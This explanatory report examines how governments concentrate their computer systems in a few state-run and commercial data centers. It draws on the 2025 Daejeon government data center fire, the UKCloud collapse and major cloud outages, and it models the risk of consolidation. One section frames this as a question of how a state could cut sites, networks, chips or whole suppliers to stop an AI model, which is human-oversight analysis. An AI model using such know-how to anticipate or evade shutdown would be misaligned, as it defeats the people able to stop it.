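# Concentration of Government Systems in Consolidated and Commercial Data Centers

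## What does it mean for government computing to be concentrated?

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a server room at South Korea's government data center in Daejeon. By the next morning, all 709 government systems in the building had stopped. That number comes from *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report on the accident and its remedies by the country's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회). Earlier accounts give 647 because officials didn't correct the count until 9 October, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*.

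Governments used to keep their computers in many small server rooms close to the offices that used them. Many governments have since moved them into a few large state-run sites, or into data centers that companies own and rent out, and some of those companies also host AI models. This matters for AI policy because a state can switch off the data centers on its territory, but before doing so to stop an AI model, it would have to know what else was running in them.

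### One certificate and what it runs on

A Korean who is about to sign a lease may need a copy of their resident registration as proof of address. They normally get it from Government24, the interior ministry's online portal. The 2025 data center fire took the portal down, and The Korea Times' *Citizens brace for prolonged disruptions after blaze knocks out gov't data center* (2025) quoted one citizen who had to postpone a moving contract because they could not get the document. Foreign residents had the same trouble with their registration certificates. In *국가정보자원관리원 화재 관련 출입국 사실증명 발급 안내* (2025), the Justice Ministry (법무부) told them to go to an immigration office and waived the fee.

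Before the certificate appears on the screen, a computer checks who is asking, finds that person in the register and produces the document. Computers that do such work for others over a network are called servers. A data center is a building that houses servers, along with the power supply, backup batteries, cooling and network links they need. The Daejeon site is a consolidated data center, a state-run site hosting the systems of many agencies that once had their own server rooms. The National Information Resources Service (NIRS), which runs the central government's data centers, looks after the infrastructure there, and each ministry runs its own services on it.

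The ministry could also rent its servers. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, which Mell and Grance wrote for the US standards agency NIST, defines cloud computing as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources that a customer can take up and release with little effort. A cloud is commercial when a company owns and operates the data centers. The ministry's certificate might then come from a machine that was running a retailer's payroll an hour earlier.

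Cloud companies divide up their data centers so that one accident does not stop everything. In a whitepaper on fault isolation, AWS, Amazon's cloud company, defines an availability zone as one or more data centers with their own power and network connections. A region is a group of zones in one area, and every AWS region has at least three. The zones in a region are up to 100 kilometers apart, far enough that one fire or flood should not reach two of them but close enough to copy data to each other within milliseconds. If the ministry runs the certificate service in two zones and one burns down, the other can keep issuing certificates. If the whole region fails, the service stops unless the ministry has arranged a copy elsewhere, because AWS copies a customer's data to another region only if the customer asks.

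A government region is a region that a cloud company reserves for government customers and keeps separate from its public regions. AWS's version, GovCloud, has its own identities and permissions, so a login for the public regions does not work there. The separation is incomplete. Route 53, the AWS service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, also answers queries from GovCloud, but the part that accepts changes runs in a public region in Virginia.

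An air-gapped region has no connection to the public internet. AWS advertises "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret cloud, which serves US intelligence and defense agencies from several regions. Such a cloud would be unsuitable for residence certificates because citizens could not reach it.

The control plane is the software administrators use to manage a cloud's machines, identities and permissions, for example to start a server or create storage. The data plane does the work itself, such as running the server that produces the certificate. AWS designs its data planes to keep going when the control plane fails. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), servers already running in the Northern Virginia region stayed healthy throughout an outage in October 2025, while attempts to start new ones failed for hours and some customers could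 not sign in to the management console.

A certificate service that already had enough servers would have kept them during the AWS outage, but it might still have been unable to work. The outage began when a software error erased the network address of DynamoDB, an AWS database service. A ministry that kept its register in DynamoDB would have been unable to reach it for almost three hours, even though the ministry's servers were working.

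### A building, a supplier or a shared layer

Government computing can be concentrated in three ways: many systems sit in one building, many agencies depend on one supplier, or many services run through one shared layer of software. Most governments have some of each. NIRS, for example, houses many ministries' systems in a few buildings and also operates them. The three are easiest to tell apart by looking at failures that involved only one of them.

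In Daejeon in 2025, the failure was in the building, while NIRS kept operating and no common program crashed. Fire directly damaged 96 systems, by the early count. Staff shut down the other 551 to protect them after the cooling and humidity controls they shared with the damaged systems went off, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"This Is So Inconvenient"... Community Centers Swamped Amid Computer Network Paralysis*.

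UKCloud was a British company that sold hosting to public bodies from two sites, in Farnborough and Corsham, according to Data Center Dynamics' *UKCloud enters liquidation*. The company was insolvent, and the official notice to creditors, *Virtual Infrastructure Group Limited and UKCloud Limited*, records that a court ordered its winding-up on 25 October 2022. The official receiver, a state insolvency officer, took over running its services. A minister told the House of Commons that a normal liquidation would not have let the government protect public services, according to Parallel Parliament's *Notification of Contingent Liabilities* (2022).

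Trendall (2022), in *Cabinet Office warned of 'serious risk' to services*, reported that UKCloud's customers then faced prices seven times what they had contracted for and had to race to move their data. All of them did move, as the responsible minister, Jeremy Quin, said in Data Center Dynamics' *No unexpected disruptions to public services from UKCloud collapse*. The machines kept running in the meantime, so customers had more notice than they would have had in a fire.

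A software fault caused a global outage of Google's cloud on 12 June 2025, although no building failed and the company was in no financial trouble. The outage lasted three hours, according to Google's incident notice (2025). The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks requests against quotas and policies. According to Google's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), engineers had cautiously introduced new code one region at a time, but nothing during that rollout triggered the faulty part. Then a policy change containing blank fields entered the system, which copied it worldwide within seconds. Service Control read the blanks in each region and crashed repeatedly. Spreading a service over several Google regions would therefore have given a customer little protection.

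The shared layer can also be a piece of network equipment. On 17 November 2023, two years before the fire, South Korea's Government24 portal went down, along with Saeol, the network public officials use to access official documents. Daum's *Gov't administrative network down for 2nd day; recovery efforts under way* gave an error in the login process as the first suspected cause. A week later, the interior ministry traced the fault to a router (a device that directs network traffic) that was losing data, according to The Korea Times' *Failure in network router cause of dayslong disruption of gov't service network* (2023). For people who needed a residence certificate, this was arguably worse than the fire. They could still queue at a community center in 2025, but in 2023 the counters failed along with the portal, and the failure took two days to fix.

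*Board of Audit and Inspection Releases Findings on 2023 National Communications Network*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that state auditors later counted 189 affected systems. A warning about the router came up at 1:42 in the morning, but the control room routinely kept its alert window closed and did not learn of the problem until 8:40. The rules allowed 105 minutes for a repair of this kind. The auditors also found that NIRS had been replacing individual ministries' equipment ahead of equipment that many systems shared. Outdated shared equipment grew by 47 percent, while outdated ministry equipment grew by just over 8 percent. One plausible explanation is that each ministry presses for its own machines rather than for shared equipment such as the router.

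A failure can also spread from one layer to another. On 20 October 2026, a building in one zone of Google's London region lost power. Customers who had everything in that zone lost all of it, as expected from the design, but customers in the two neighboring zones also had errors. Google Cloud (2026) gives two main reasons. Work that moved out of the failed zone used up the spare capacity in the neighboring zones, and control planes for the whole region kept sending requests to components in the building without power. Google designs its regional services to survive the loss of a zone, and describes these failures as unexpected.

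### The vocabulary of recovery

Disaster recovery (DR) means the arrangements for resuming a service elsewhere after its main site fails. Planners set two targets for it. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest outage they are prepared to accept. NIST's glossary entry *RPO* defines the second target, the recovery point objective (RPO), as the point in time to which data must be recovered after an outage, but people usually state it as a length of time. With an RPO of five minutes, anyone who registered a new address in the five minutes before the failure may have to register it again.

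Designs for a second site differ mainly in how much is already running there, and therefore in cost. These definitions follow the National AI Strategy Committee. In an active-active design, two or more centers run the service at once and share the traffic, so if one fails, the rest keep the service running. In an active-standby design, the main center runs the service alone, and if it fails, staff switch to a standby system, possibly a smaller one, at a distant center. Storage replication keeps only a copy of the data, so someone has to rebuild the service on other servers before it can resume.

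Backup means copying data and keeping the copies. Off-site backup means storing them far away in case the originals are lost. The committee does not count either as a disaster recovery (DR) system, and it wants agencies to make backups even if they have a DR system. That seems right, since a system that copies every change immediately will also copy a mistaken deletion.

Resident registration falls in the committee's top class, A1. The committee proposes that systems in this class run active-active, recover from an outage within an hour and lose no data. It would accept a recovery time of one to five days for budget accounting.

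### Ways to cut a site

All the failures so far were accidents or bankruptcies. A cut, by contrast, is a deliberate act that stops computing at a site, by ending an account, isolating the network or switching off power. A government that wanted to stop an AI model could choose from several cuts, listed below roughly from narrow to broad.

1. One model or one account. The provider withdraws a model or closes a single customer's account, and everything else in the building runs on. Residence certificates keep coming unless the certificate service itself uses that model or account.
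2. The AI chips. The operator turns off the specialized processors on which large models train and run, and leaves the ordinary servers on. This works only where the chips have their own racks and circuits, and any agency that uses the same chips loses them too.
3. The network. The site loses its links to the outside. Nobody can use a model there remotely, and nobody can get a certificate from there either. The machines still have power, however, so a training run with all its data on site could in principle continue.
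4. The building's power. Everything inside stops, whatever it was doing. Cutting the grid supply may not be enough, because large sites have batteries and generators; the London site went dark only because a misconfigured controller kept its generators from starting. Coming back is slow as well. Power returned to the London halls about 80 minutes after the batteries ran out, but most customers waited almost five hours more while engineers checked and repaired storage.
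5. A whole region. All the zones stop together, so a service that its owner had spread over several zones stops with them. Only services with a working copy in another region, or with another provider, survive.
6. A whole supplier. Every region goes, along with the accounts and the control plane. An agency then needs a different provider and a copy of its data that the old one did not hold. UKCloud's customers came closest to this, and they had time to move.

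The order is only approximate, because one ministry's account may support more government work than a small building does. A cut may also be hard to limit to its intended target. In Daejeon, power to the burning room went off at 23:02, and less than four hours later the shutdown of the entire center had begun.

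## Why did governments move their systems to so few sites and suppliers?

The Daejeon center opened in 2005 in a former research building that NIRS rents from KT, a telecommunications company. In 2012 NIRS introduced G-Cloud, a government cloud in which ministries share a pool of machines. A former NIRS official told the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee that the center originally kept its backup batteries in a separate basement room and put them in the server rooms after G-Cloud arrived. By 2025 the building had run out of space and power.

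South Korea's government systems are less consolidated than the Daejeon fire made them seem. The committee counts 15,890 systems across all public bodies, housed in 1,474 facilities, and Daejeon held less than 5 percent of the systems. The site mattered because some of its systems, such as Government24, serve the whole country.

### Closing federal data centers

In 2010 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending, began a drive to close and merge US federal data centers. Congress backed it in 2014 with the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA), and OMB followed in 2016 with the Data Center Optimization Initiative. By August 2018 agencies had closed 6,250 of the 12,166 data centers they owned and planned to close another 1,200, according to the trade magazine Mission Critical. Route Fifty's *Data center optimization*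 (2019) noted that they had no plans to close the remaining 4,700 or so.

Closures then slowed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 102 in fiscal year 2019, 96 in 2020 and 58 in 2021. Agencies had closed 20 more by August 2022 and planned another 58 before the fiscal year ended, according to GAO's latest count, in *Data Center Optimization* (2023). They reported $612 million in savings for 2021. GAO puts the total for 2012 to 2021 at $6.6 billion, including spending that agencies avoided as well as cut. GovCIO reports that data centers were later removed from the scorecard that tracks compliance with FITARA, after every agency had earned an A.

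These counts are a poor guide to how many rooms still hold federal servers. In 2019 OMB narrowed its definition of a data center, which removed about 2,000 facilities from the reports. Many would keep running, and GAO wanted agencies to continue reporting them because each was a possible target for a cyberattack.

### Renting from a few companies

The same White House also wanted agencies to own fewer computers. Its "cloud first" policy of December 2010 made a commercial or shared cloud the default wherever a secure, reliable and affordable one existed. Under the 2019 successor, "Cloud Smart", agencies were to choose whatever suited the job, whether or not it was cloud. Intelligence agencies signed a large cloud contract of their own, C2S, and the Pentagon later signed JWCC.

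Britain adopted its Cloud First policy in 2013 and still has it. Under the policy, public bodies should make the public cloud their first choice, according to the government technology blog post *Government's Cloud First Policy is 12!* (2025). This is mandatory for central government and strongly recommended for other public bodies.

The British policy of preferring to rent also asks departments to use a range of suppliers, but the way they buy makes that difficult. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, described the arrangements in *Appendix K* (2025) of its report on the cloud market. The government's central purchasing agency has negotiated terms with six companies: AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Any public body can use those terms. Departments can also buy from a catalogue called G-Cloud (unrelated to the Korean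 system) without holding a competition. A department that changes supplier may have to pay fees to move its data out and engineers to rebuild its software for the new cloud. The purchasing agency now promotes a route that requires competition, but departments generally still prefer the catalogue.

Some of those who complained about these arrangements had an interest in the outcome, because they were smaller suppliers or former employees of UKCloud, which went bankrupt in 2022. But their account is consistent with a tender by HM Revenue & Customs, the tax authority, which wanted to move its on-premise servers to a "hyperscaler", the industry's word for the largest cloud companies. Computer Weekly reported that Oracle and Microsoft left the process early, then IBM and Google pulled out, leaving AWS as the only bidder.

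In Japan, strict technical requirements had a similar effect. The government's digital policy body, the Digital Agency, offers national and local bodies a shared "government cloud" of approved commercial services. Suppliers had to meet 305 requirements in fiscal 2023. Only American companies had qualified until March 2026, when Sakura Internet became the first Japanese supplier, alongside four US companies, according to Jiji Press's *Sakura Internet Formally Selected as "Govt Cloud" Provider* (2026).

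Since December 2024, Japanese law has required national agencies to consider the shared cloud whenever they build a system, according to a Digital Agency (2025) notice to suppliers. They do not have to choose it. Use grew quickly, from 44 uses in fiscal 2022 to more than 4,500 by July 2025, according to a presentation by Yamamoto (2025), the Digital Agency's chief cloud officer.

### Do Britain and Singapore have no state-run data centers?

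According to the minutes of the Korean committee's task force for 21 October 2025, Britain and Singapore use commercial clouds so widely that neither has any data centers or computing organizations run directly by government.

The claim that governments moved their systems to a few sites and suppliers is exaggerated for Britain, though it is closer to the truth about who runs the buildings than about who runs the computers. The Treasury has got rid of all its on-premise systems, but only about 60 percent of public sector systems run in a cloud, according to an official review cited in City AM's *Treasury invests £63m in cloud services amid public sector overhaul*. Departments still own physical servers, and Computer Weekly's *Data dive* (2026) found that many of these are in data centers such as those of Crown Hosting, a joint venture between the Cabinet Office and a private operator.

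In 2018, Singapore announced a five-year plan to move most government systems to commercial clouds. The plan covered less sensitive systems and excluded more highly classified ones, so the claim probably overstates Singapore's position too.

### How much of the money goes to which companies

British estimates of government cloud spending differ almost tenfold. The government puts the figure at more than £1 billion a year in its blog post *Improving public sector spending with the cloud cost data solution* (2025). Computer Weekly's *This rise of the splinternet?* (2026) used data from the procurement analysts Tussell on the 150 technology companies that earned most from the public sector. Of the £17.7 billion those companies received in 2023/24, £9.9 billion went to hyperscalers or to firms that resell their services.

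The larger number, £9.9 billion, cannot be cloud spending alone. All British customers, public and private, spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, according to IBC's account of the CMA's findings. The £9.9 billion includes everything paid to resellers such as Capgemini, which also sell consultancy. A more reliable result from the same data is that 95 percent of the public bodies covered spent something on hyperscale cloud.

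Each company's share of government cloud business can't be calculated from Tussell's list, because it shows AWS under its own name but the other big clouds mostly through resellers. The closest available figures are the CMA's for the whole British cloud market, in which AWS and Microsoft each have up to 40 percent and Google has up to 10 percent, though shares of government business may differ. The CMA found that AWS and Microsoft had "significant unilateral market power" but accepted voluntary commitments on data-transfer fees and compatibility, according to The Next Web's *Britain's public sector runs on US cloud* (2026).

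South Korea has market shares for the public sector itself, though they are older. In 2022 KT Cloud had 42.2 percent of the public-sector cloud market, NHN Cloud 17.2 percent and Naver Cloud 15.6 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Aftermath of National Network Outage... Growing Expectations for the Public Cloud Market*. Together, these three Korean companies had 75 percent. No foreign company had the security certificate needed to sell to public bodies until Microsoft obtained one in December 2024, Park reported at the time. That certificate covered only the lowest of three levels, for systems with public data and no personal information. Keeping American companies out had therefore changed which companies led the market, but three companies still had most of it.

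Korea's government also rented less of its computing than Britain's did. Cloud use among Korean public bodies was only 18 percent in 2022, against a target of 70 percent by 2026. A supplier with a large share of Korea's small government cloud market therefore puts less of the state at risk than a supplier with the same share would in Britain.

### Where government websites are hosted

Spending figures cover only a few countries, but *Of Choices and Control* (Kumar, Carisimo and colleagues, 2024) traced government websites in 61 countries that are home to 82 percent of the world's internet users. The researchers listed the sites of ministries, agencies and state-owned companies, then connected through a server inside each country to see what a local citizen would see. Their software followed links up to seven levels deep from each landing page and found just over a million web addresses on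 13,483 hosts.

For each host, they looked up the network that answered and checked by hand whether a government owned it. They then estimated where the server was, partly by timing its replies, since the delay limits how far away it could be.

Outside companies served 62 percent of the addresses and 53 percent of the data. Their share was 90 percent in Argentina but 2 percent in neighboring Uruguay. Servers in the government's own country hosted 87 percent of the addresses. Mexico was one exception, with 79 percent of its addresses on servers in the United States.

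Renting does not always concentrate a government's data on one network. Among the 19 countries that relied mainly on state networks, 12 served more than half of their data from a single network, compared with 8 of the 25 that relied mainly on global companies. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a government can add another supplier by signing a contract, whereas a second network of its own requires construction and capital.

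But many governments use the same companies. Cloudflare, which delivers websites and shields them from attack, served 49 of the 61 governments, while Amazon and Microsoft each served around 30. A country can spread its sites over several networks and still share all of those networks with dozens of other governments. A fault at Cloudflare could affect many governments at once, even if none of them depended on it for everything.

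The study covers public web pages and leaves out everything behind a login, including tax records and benefit payments. It counts a page of press releases as much as a page for filing a tax return. It also can't show how many buildings a network uses. A state network might use one server room or ten, and Cloudflare often delivers copies of pages whose originals are stored elsewhere.

Computer Weekly's *Data dive* looked at 19 British departments and 10 local councils in 2026, using public records of their web and email addresses. It found 2,823 connections to infrastructure, of which 466 led to Microsoft, 264 to Google and 137 to Amazon. Computer Weekly described this as dominance by three companies, although 1,894 connections, or two thirds, led to infrastructure that it classed as the government's own. These counts don't measure how dependent the departments are, because they don't show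 how much computing each connection supports. Dependence is clearer at the Department for Transport, which had 79 percent of its identified footprint at Google.

### The case for fewer sites

Lower cost is the easiest advantage to document, and the best figure for it is the $6.6 billion in savings that US agencies reported. Some of the savings come from doing common work once. Japan's Digital Agency explains on its *Government cloud* page that agencies using the country's shared cloud can start from standard templates for security, networks and monitoring, so their staff have less to design and check.

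Skilled staff are also scarce. NIRS had about 300 civil servants and 1,000 contract workers, and a former official told the Korean committee that government pay made good people hard to hire. If those 1,300 people were spread across the country's 1,474 public computing facilities, there would be fewer than one per facility. Yamamoto cites Japan's falling population as a reason to replace the different systems that municipalities had each built on their own.

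Protection was another reason. Large sites can afford guards, spare generators and staff who watch for intruders around the clock, while small sites often lack even basic precautions. In June 2025, three months before the fire in Daejeon, 69.5 percent of the Korean facilities running systems in the two most important grades had not separated their batteries from their other equipment. The hazard that led to the fire was therefore also common at the sites that could have been used instead of Daejeon.

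The *State of digital government review* (2025) reports that a quarter of the British organizations that answered a government survey had a critical outage in 2024. The public sector uses both clouds and its own servers, so this figure doesn't show which were more reliable.

Owen Sayers, a consultant who has worked on British police systems for more than 20 years, accepts that separate services were expensive. But he told Computer Weekly that they were resilient, because when one organization lost its service, the others kept theirs. Large sites may still be better run and fail less often, but cause more harm when they do fail.

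### One hundred systems in one place

Suppose a government has 100 systems, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of losing its site. If every system has its own site and the sites fail independently, the government loses an average of one system a year. If all 100 share one site with the same risk, the average is also one a year, but the government loses all 100 systems at once in one year out of 100, on average, and none in the other years.

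The averages don't show how unevenly losses can fall across years. With separate sites, the chance of losing at least one system in a year is 63 percent, but the chance of losing five or more is only about 0.3 percent. The chance of losing all 100 is 0.01 to the 100th power, which is effectively zero, compared with 1 percent when all the systems are at one site.

Losing 100 systems at once probably does more than 100 times the harm of losing one. Staff who could repair one system in a day have to queue 100 repairs, and the office that would have handled requests on paper may have lost its own records too. If the harm were exactly 100 times as great, the two arrangements would be equally bad on average. If harm instead grows with the square of the number of systems lost, losing ten together is 100 times as bad as losing one.

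For separate sites, the average of the squared number is the variance plus the square of the mean, or 0.99 + 1 = 1.99. For a single site with a yearly chance *q* of failing, it is *q* × 100², or 10,000*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 0.000199, about 0.02 percent. The single site must therefore be 50 times safer than each small one to break even. Other assumptions about harm give other answers:

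| If harm grows with … | The single site breaks even at a yearly chance of … | It must be safer than a small site by a factor of … |
|---|---|---|
| the number of systems lost | 1% | 1 |
| that number to the power 1.5 | 0.14%, or one in 730 | 7 |
| its square | 0.02%, or one in 5,000 | 50 |
| its cube | 0.0005%, or one in 200,000 | 2,000 |

A factor of 7 seems achievable for a good data center replacing neglected server rooms. A factor of 50 is much less plausible without a second site. Daejeon had been open for about 20 years when it burned, and a site with a one in 5,000 yearly chance of total failure would have only a 0.4 percent chance of failing in that time. But this report includes Daejeon because it failed, so it's a biased sample. Among 50 such sites, the chance of at least one failing in 20 years would be 18 percent. The fire is strong evidence that the Daejeon building wasn't that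 safe, but much weaker evidence about consolidated data centers in general.

Governments can also choose a number of sites between one and 100. If they put 100 systems at ten sites, with ten systems at each, and harm grows with the square of the number of systems that fail at once, each site needs to be only about five times safer than a site with one system. They might still keep much of the saving in staff and equipment.

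Dispersal can also make a service less reliable when it depends on several systems. Suppose that issuing a residence certificate takes three systems, and that any site has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the systems are at three separate sites, the service has almost a 3 percent chance of being interrupted that year, compared with 1 percent if they share a site. A service that needed 100 systems, each at a different site, would have a 63 percent chance. It therefore makes sense to keep systems that need each other at the same site, and to put groups that can work independently at different sites.

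The example also assumes that the separate sites fail independently, but they may not if they share a router or a supplier. For a service that runs in several zones of a commercial cloud, the relevant *q* is the chance of losing the region or the supplier. Better engineering makes accidents less likely in either case, but it does much less to prevent a deliberate cut, because fire walls and spare generators don't make a government less likely to order one.

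## What did the Daejeon fire disable, and why did recovery take 95 days?

The fire started during work to move 384 lithium-ion battery packs from the server room to the basement. NIRS hired contractors for the job in 2025 because a 2022 fire at another data center, in Pangyo, had made it aware of the danger of keeping such batteries next to servers. The packs belonged to the uninterruptible power supply, which keeps servers running for a while when the mains fail. They stood about 60 centimeters from the servers, and their ten-year service life had ended a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Network outage forces gov't services to turn to paper documents*.

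### How the fire started

State auditors published their findings on the fire in September 2026. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) describes how people without a license came to dismantle the battery racks. NIRS had signed a 3.04 billion won contract with two companies. Korean law generally forbids subcontracting electrical work, but one company passed its whole share to the other, which passed its own share to a third company. That company then gave the dismantling job to two firms that had not registered for electrical work.

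NIRS could have noticed. Between July and September 2025 it held ten progress meetings, and one of its two contractors attended none of them. In August a site manager told NIRS that outside workers were coming, but NIRS did not check who they were.

These workers switched off only one of the eight battery racks and did not insulate the cables properly, according to Herald Business (2026). The auditors believe sparks between the fourth and fifth racks started the fire. This is hard to reconcile with Vice Interior Minister Kim Minjae's statement to reporters the day after the fire, reported by The Asia Business Daily, that the battery had already been disconnected from power. The criminal investigation was still open in October 2026, when prosecutors asked the police to investigate further, Yonhap reported.

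The national fire agency had also tried to inspect the building before the fire, but a NIRS official refused because the server rooms were a security zone. The inspection would have covered the room that later burned. Herald Business dates the refusal to May 2024, but The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) puts the request five months before the fire.

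### From the first spark to the first restart

Most of these times come from the National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회). The time firefighters began using water comes from Herald Business.

- **26 September, about 20:15.** A battery in server room 7-1, on the fifth floor, gives off sparks and catches fire.
- **23:02.** Staff cut the power to the room.
- **23:13.** Firefighters start spraying water.
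- **27 September, 02:50 to 06:20.** Staff shut down every system in the building.
- **08:10.** The government declares its highest level of alert.
- **18:00.** The fire is out.
- **28 September, 05:30.** Cooling works again in the six server rooms on floors two to four.
- **11:25.** Network and security equipment starts up.
- **20:00.** Staff begin to restart the systems.

Firefighters used no water for the first three hours, partly because NIRS had asked them to hold back for fear of damaging the computer network. Under NIRS's own manual, staff should have cut the power to the room and put up waterproof sheets before the fire engines arrived, but they did neither. Meanwhile, the batteries went into thermal runaway, a chain reaction in which an overheating cell sets off the cells around it. The attempt to save the servers probably made the damage worse, since room 7-1 burned out completely.

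Kim explained that staff turned off the undamaged systems because officials feared the servers would quickly overheat without cooling. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a full server room without cooling can become hot enough to damage them. The orderly shutdown protected the machines and their data but stopped every service they supported.

Without cooling, staff had little choice but to shut the systems down. The shutdown did so much harm because almost nothing was ready to take over at another site. Staff took three and a half hours to switch everything off, and almost 38 more hours passed before the first restarts, because the cooling had to work before the network could start, and the network before the systems.

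### What stopped working

The first count of 647 systems consisted of 436 services for the public and 211 internal government networks, according to The Korea Times. The fire destroyed 96 of the 647. Besides Government24, people lost access to mobile ID cards, postal banking, welfare services, the government's petition portal and the system for sending multimedia reports to the 119 emergency number.

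The fire broke out on a Friday evening, so officials had a weekend to restore the most-used services. By 8:30 on Monday morning, Government24, postal banking and the 119 multimedia system were running again, according to The Asia Business Daily (2025). Existing mobile IDs also worked, but nobody could get a new one.

Less prominent services took longer to restore. The government's procurement site was still down on Monday, which halted all bids and orders due to start that day. Families could not book cremations through the national system and had to contact each crematorium themselves. The Korea Times reported that an official at a community center in Seoul used sticky notes to list the services that were still unavailable, including the issuing of resident ID cards.

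Officials also lost email and On-nara, the system they use to write, approve and exchange documents. Email was back by Monday, but On-nara was not, and some ministries, reportedly including the trade ministry, processed urgent paperwork by hand. On-nara returned during the October holiday period, less than two weeks after the fire, according to The Asia Business Daily.

The outage also disrupted organizations whose own computers were working. Banks had trouble opening accounts through their apps and issuing digital certificates because they check customers' identities against government systems that were down. The state-owned Korea Housing Finance Corporation warned of delays to mortgages and loan guarantees. A list of the systems in the Daejeon building would therefore not have shown every service that depended on them.

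The list of 647 systems was incomplete because NIRS had also lost N-TOPS, the internal management system that recorded what was in the building. Officials raised the count to 709 only after they restored N-TOPS.

Local governments had even less information. Busan Metropolitan City opened its disaster headquarters on 28 September and sent residents' questions to a single call center. It also asked the central government for a detailed list of affected services, with expected recovery dates, so its staff could answer those questions. The central government had decided not to publish details of the 96 destroyed systems, which drew criticism because the organizations that used them could have made other arrangements if they had known the details.

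### Tracking diseases with web forms

The Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency lost its Infectious Disease Information System for a month, until 28 October. Doctors normally report cases to a local health center, which enters them into the system, while laboratories send in results automatically. The agency's staff then look for outbreaks in the data. A recovery system spread over several regions was still under development when the fire started.

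The agency replaced the system with three simpler channels. The most dangerous diseases, such as Middle East respiratory syndrome and viral hemorrhagic fevers, produce few cases but need an immediate response, so doctors reported them by phone to the agency's 1339 call center. Diseases in the next two classes, such as chickenpox and scarlet fever, produced too many cases for the call center, so doctors phoned or faxed them to their health center, where staff typed them into an online form. The agency had this form ready within 24 hours, using Naver Forms, a standalone commercial tool. Hospitals and clinics that monitor influenza and COVID-19 filled in spreadsheets and uploaded them through Google Forms.

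After the old system was restored, health centers entered the official notifications from the outage. The system then had 4,098 cases across 21 diseases, compared with 3,913 in the online form. The agency reports a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of disease counts.

This correlation is a weak test, because it would be just as high if the form had missed half the cases of every disease. The totals are a better test, and by that measure the form captured about 95 percent of the cases. It did worse for some diseases, recording 350 cases of hepatitis C compared with 401 in the restored system, and 84 cases of whooping cough compared with 98. Some of the missing cases may have entered the restored system only after a laboratory confirmed them, in which case the form was more accurate than these numbers suggest.

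The agency could therefore still see roughly how much disease there was, because counting cases takes very little data. The forms contained no names or ID numbers, so staff couldn't have used them to look up a patient, and a pension office or land registry couldn't have worked from such simple records. The forms also ran on Naver's and Google's computers, which the fire had not affected. If the agency had lost access to those too, it would have had to rely on phones, faxes and paper.

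### The files that nobody could restore

Officials permanently lost the contents of G-Drive, a shared storage system for their work documents. About 191,000 officials in 74 agencies had used it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). It held 858 terabytes (Tom's Hardware, *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way*), or about 4.5 gigabytes per user.

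The explanation given soon after the fire was that G-Drive had no external backup because its large-capacity, low-performance storage made one impossible. The auditors later said that NIRS had chosen to leave G-Drive out of its backups because it held large amounts of unstructured data, meaning files of many kinds rather than database records. Herald Business adds that a collection of the fire agency's data was lost for the same reason.

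The auditors' account is more convincing. A large store on slow disks can still be copied, though it takes a long time, and even a backup several months old would have saved most of the files. The effect on the government's work is harder to judge because officials may have kept copies of some files elsewhere, such as in email attachments or On-nara.

### How quickly the systems came back

The figures below come from the government's disaster headquarters and the National AI Strategy Committee. The first row uses the original count of 647 systems, and the others use the corrected count of 709.

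| Date | Days since the fire began | Systems running | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 3 | 47 of 647 | 7.3% |
| 9 October | 13 | 193 of 709 | 27.2% |
| 11 October | 15 | 238 of 709 | 33.6% |
| 15 October | 19 | 309 of 709 | 43.6% |
| 14 November | 49 | 693 of 709 | 97.7% |
| 30 December | 95 | 709 of 709 | 100% |

The usual figure of 95 days is how long it took to restore all 709 systems, though only 16 were still down on day 49. If systems came back at a steady pace between the dates in the table, the average system was down for about 25 days.

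That was still much longer than officials had expected. On the first weekend they warned that operations could take up to two weeks to return to normal. By Monday they expected to need about four weeks to move the 96 destroyed systems to the NIRS center in Daegu and restart them. They later decided to rebuild systems in Daejeon wherever that was quicker. Only 16 systems moved to Daegu, and these were the last to return.

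The government sorts its systems into four grades by importance, and the more important ones generally came back sooner. On 11 October, 30 of the 40 Grade 1 systems were running, compared with 75 of the 340 in Grade 4, according to The Asia Business Daily's *238 Systems Restored After NIRA Fire... Recovery Rate at 33.6%*.

Recovery of the most important systems, those in Grade 1, then almost stopped for a few days. The Asia Business Daily's *309 National Information Resources Service Systems Restored After Fire* gives a Grade 1 recovery rate of 77.5 percent on 15 October, which works out to 31 systems. Staff had restored 71 systems in four days, but only one was in Grade 1.

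### Why it took so long

The illegal subcontracting helps explain the fire, but not why recovery took months. A well-prepared government could have restored its main services within hours of the same fire.

Damage to equipment explains only part of the delay. According to the first count, 551 systems had not burned. The later count added 62 systems, and officials did not say how many of those had burned. Only 309 systems in total were running on 15 October, 19 days after the fire, so at least 242 of the 551 were still off.

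Recovery was slow partly because a system with an undamaged server could still depend on a damaged room. Dust had filled the other two rooms on the fifth floor. Staff finished cleaning room 8 on 5 October but restored its power only on 11 October, and they were still cleaning storage units in room 7 on 17 October. The auditors also found that 237 of the 709 systems had kept their original data and their backup in the same server room, where the fire destroyed both. That is more than twice the number of systems that officials had first described as destroyed.

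It's not clear how NIRS rebuilt those 237 systems. Remote backups may have helped, since NIRS had them for 352 systems. But a NIRS official told the committee that recovery from backups was slow because staff had to restore much of the data by hand and wait for new equipment.

#### No second site ready to take over

The committee found that no system at NIRS had an active-active design. Weaker arrangements were also rare. Of the 647 systems in the first count, 28 had a standby server elsewhere and 19 had a remote copy of their storage, according to data that lawmaker Yoon Kunyoung's office obtained after the fire. None of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server.

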